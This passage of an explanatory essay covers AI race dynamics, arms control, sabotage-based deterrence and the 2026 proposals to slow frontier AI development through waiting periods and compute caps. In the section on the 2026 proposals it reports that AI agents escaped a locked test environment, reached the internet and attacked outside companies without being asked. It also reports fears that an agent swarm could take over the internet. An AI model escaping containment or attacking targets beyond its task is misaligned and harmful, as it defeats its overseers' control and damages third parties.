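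Nuclear weapons show that copying can also be slow. Shulman and Armstrong note that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, although its spies had thoroughly infiltrated the American project. Britain, which had taken part in that project, took seven years. Both countries had to build an industry as well as learn a method, so the delays are more relevant to a follower without chips than to one that already has large data centres.

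### How the expected prize affects the race

In the race model, a more valuable lead corresponds to greater enmity, because losing to a rival becomes worse. Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and $\mu$ is 1. If enmity is 0.5, they take every precaution. If they come to believe that the winner will dominate the loser, and enmity rises to 1, the risk of disaster at equilibrium is 50%. This increase in risk comes entirely from the change in their expectations, since neither team has become more capable and AI is not improving any faster.

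So the expectation of a rapid takeoff could increase the danger even if the takeoff turned out to be slow. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly attribute the risk of an all-out race to the expectation that the first country to reach human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Expecting a rapid takeoff could also help cause one, if it led governments to pay for more chips and let companies test less, though it would not guarantee one.

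### Arms control

The same expectation is also a reason to cooperate. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addressed the claim that attempts to slow AI development must fail because countries compete. Supporters of this claim sometimes cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation, and Shulman examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons. In their 2011 paper, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that countries would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder.

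Countries would gain more from cooperating to control AI than from nuclear arms control, because a nuclear balance can be stable, while an intelligence explosion would expose every country either to an accident or to domination by whoever achieved it first. Cooperation would also be harder, because AI is so useful for other purposes and because research needs only skilled people and computers, which are easier to hide than the equipment for making a bomb. Penalties might also come too late, since a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be able to ignore sanctions that a country caught building nuclear weapons has to live with.

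The point about hiding has weakened since 2011. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Wildeford and Delaney had already warned, however, that developers may learn to spread the work over many smaller sites. Even when a data centre is visible, outsiders can't see what its computers are doing, and inspectors who could find out might also learn things useful in a war.

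War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the two were equally strong and both vulnerable. A race whose winner might gain a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. This problem is serious if both countries expect to win, but less so if both are unsure or fear that the winner will lose control of its AI.

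### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might also restrain each other by force. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Fear of sabotage would keep any country from trying. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that countries should threaten to disrupt fully autonomous AI research, because it is the most plausible route to a lead that rivals could not close.

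The proposal works only if rivals notice such research in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China are both prone to miss important developments in each other's laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja say that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks autonomous research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that most projections give months to years. If they are right, deterrence might prevent a two-year takeoff, but it would be least reliable against the very short takeoffs that make a lead most dangerous.

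Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the threats would be credible. Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. An attack on data centres might fail, and the victim could rebuild them or move the work elsewhere. It could also lead to war, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider precise triggers unnecessary. They point out that American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no rival seems eager to find out how destructive it would have to be.

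*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, assesses the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its objection that a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. They reply that the threat would still slow the country down, because protecting its data centres and laboratories would take resources away from research.

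That reply is plausible, and it describes one way intense rivalry could slow a takeoff; sabotage itself would be another. But threats could also speed a takeoff up. A developer that expects rivals to attack once they discover that AI is doing all its research has reason to hide this and to rush through the vulnerable period with less testing. Which effect is larger would depend on how well rivals could see what the developer was doing. Nobody has tried this kind of deterrence, so there is no record to settle the question.

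Other strategists would rather make it less dangerous to come second. Frelinger and Mueller propose making AI infrastructure more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. In the race model, a country confident of surviving its rival's success has less enmity, and so less reason to give up safety for speed. That confidence would be easier to justify if the rival's lead amounted to four months of progress rather than 40.

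## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

Nobody has tried deterrence by sabotage, but in 2026 AI companies and governments began to discuss slowing down by agreement. Chalmers would have called a decision to slow down a motivational defeater, and the race models suggest that competitors will find it hard to slow down alone. The events between June and December are a small first test of that prediction.

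### From an open letter to a waiting period

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic argued that without one, many actors in many countries would keep developing the technology "at breakneck speed" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

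A week later, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among them. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. OpenAI's statement on the letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also placed the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future". Dean Ball, who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

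On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked companies to slow down now. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

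The essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that parts of the second were legally difficult without government support.

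Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Dario Amodei's call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026). Neither endorsement set a limit on what the company would do, and The Business Times (2026), in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development*, reported that it was unclear how far the companies would go. President Trump said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* (The Times of Israel).

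The most specific proposal came on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power over the pace of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

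Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, rather than 60 days. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors to keep up in the race. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had briefly fallen below the offer price.

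### What was binding by early December

No American law or international agreement required anyone to slow down. Anthropic had promised a waiting period but could withdraw that promise. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws, such as California's 2025 law, either poorly covered companies' use of AI in their own research or did not specify what companies had to report.

In July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, could become the first comprehensive American framework for overseeing frontier AI. The bill's prospects may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

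SB 27, a California bill introduced in early December, would require the largest developers to wait a set time after last changing a frontier model before using it to automate their research. The rule would take effect in April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). During the wait, developers could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill would also cap the share of compute they spend on frontier research. It applies only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

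The United States and China took a smaller step around a state visit in September, when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed the move. A hotline may help after an accident, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

The voluntary measures are real but would slow AI development only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects with the AI Futures Project's model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout a takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue, though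 Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions.

The estimates suggest why a company might recommend a 60-day wait but adopt a 14-day one. If a company with a four-month lead over its nearest rival adopted the longer wait alone, it would lose about half its lead by the time it had automated its research, and roughly all of it by the next milestone. With the shorter wait, it would lose a month at most. Events in 2026 so far show that a company will accept a small handicap without waiting for its rivals, but not that any will accept a large one. OpenAI did lose weeks or months to paused training and a cancelled release, but those followed safety failures, not an agreement.

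### What supporters assume about competition

The case for pacing is that a takeoff would not give safety researchers and public institutions the time they need. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers, but believes an extra year or two with current models to study could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland estimates that the proposed 60 to 90 days would provide less than half a year of extra time, so the rest of that year or two would have to come from the law's other provisions.

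Coordination is part of the case because a company that slows down alone loses ground. But Amodei also thinks competition can encourage caution. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" works best for a leading company, and Amodei admits that staying in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company competing on both safety and capabilities draws others into both races. Recruitment can plausibly spread practices that require little sacrifice. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress, since the rival would lose ground while everybody benefited from the slower field.

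Amodei rejects a pause as undesirable and infeasible, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. This assumes that China would continue if America stopped. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project draw the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. They think making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed. Amodei's plan requires a lead large enough that America can use some of it for safety work. The AI Futures plan depends on China preferring a slowdown to a race, and a hotline for incidents does not show whether it does.

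### Objections

Some critics see the proposals as a way for leading companies to protect themselves. In the September essay, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that suit its own business. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after filing confidentially to go public. The charge assumes that large companies gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. This is plausible for audits and resident evaluators, but much less so for a waiting period, which costs nothing to set up and restricts only companies with a new frontier model. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm, and a company seeking protection would not be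 expected to request either. The timing of the share offering is some evidence about motives, but it has no bearing on whether a waiting period would work.

Foreign rivals are a more serious difficulty. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could therefore match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own chips. Parrack adds that a few months' lead is worth little while China can steal models, and that slower development would give companies time to protect them.

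America's advantage in compute is enough for a moderate slowdown, but a large one needs either China's agreement or a bigger advantage. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, which they estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company starts at 64%. If an American company made that cut and a Chinese one with 3.5 times less compute stayed at 64%, the American company would have about 18% less compute for research than its rival. China could also pool the chips of several companies, an objection that Parrack considers. Amodei would try to preserve America's advantage through export controls on chips. Parekh notes that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells them, has been on the other side of the argument over China all year.

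Compliance with any limit also has to be verified. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would need to know what all of a company's compute was doing, as well as having a calendar and a list of models. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could otherwise break the rule by running the new model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland proposes regular reports on how companies divide their compute between research, safety and customers, with independent auditors to check them. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a willing company can let evaluators in. Getting evaluators into a rival country's data centres would be far harder, and Amodei's third step leaves that problem open.

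Slowing AI development would also have drawbacks. The think tank IFP lists slower economic growth and later cures for diseases. Amodei has a strong reason to take these seriously, since he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. IFP would slow research only if automation crossed a threshold of severe risk, and would then move resources towards putting existing AI to use. Larsen and Dean's cap works similarly. In their example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so people would get more use out of current models while they waited for better ones, but they would still have to wait for any cure that only a better model could find. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also abuse its powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

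*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means, so supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive and opponents can attack plans nobody has made. That was a fair complaint about the July letter, but the waiting period is definite enough to analyse.

### The waiting period as a floor on generation time

Amodei presents the wait as a way to stop self-improvement from accelerating out of control. The inference below comes from applying Ord's theorem to the proposal, and Amodei does not draw it.

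If every new model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next, at most about four to six generations can follow one another in a year. The theorem then rules out singular growth. But the rule does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, so growth can still be very fast.

| Waiting period | Most generations per year | Time to a hundredfold gain, at 50% per generation | Gain per generation for a hundredfold rise in one year |
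|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 5.5 months | 1.2-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 2 years | 2.2-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 3 years | 3.2-fold |

*The fastest the rule would allow, if research and training took no time at all.*

With gains of 50%, a takeoff could happen within three years even under the longest of these waits, and within months under Anthropic's 14-day wait. Real generations would take longer than the waits alone. If training took a month, the three waits would allow at most about eight, four and three generations a year.

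A company would also keep working during the wait, using older models. With a 60-day wait, it could still finish a new model every month, each built with the help of a model two months older. The rule limits how many times a year one improvement can contribute to the next, but not how many models the company finishes. This helps explain why Lifland's estimated delays are so short. The wait matters little while people do much of the research and each generation takes a year, but it could lengthen a generation from one month to three.

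The floor holds only if the rule covers every improvement that feeds back into research. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might make many small improvements and use each one immediately. Lifland's estimates rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to all of them. Regulators could close most of this gap by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, so that small gains would add up until they triggered another wait.

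A compute cap has nearly the opposite effect. With the earlier value of 0.6 for $\lambda$, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% would immediately slow progress to about 42% of its previous rate. But if growth would otherwise reach infinity in finite time, a constant reduction only delays that point, whereas the wait prevents it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining the two, to get an immediate slowdown from the cap and a longer-term one from the wait.

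Neither measure limits growth directly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a cap on how much a technology can increase per unit of time, which regulators adjust as they learn. It shows that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee when people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Chan and colleagues also suggest that policymakers consider limiting capability gains within a given period. For AI, such limits would require an accepted measure of capability, but a waiting period would not.

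The agency could turn the wait into a rough cap of this kind by using its power to lengthen it. Holding growth to tenfold a year, about the rate at which effective compute already grows, requires a wait of 64 days if each generation improves capability by 50%, almost six months if each triples it, and a full year if each increases it tenfold. The power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than its initial length. The agency would need that power most when each generation brought a large gain, which is also when a rival abroad could benefit most from not waiting.
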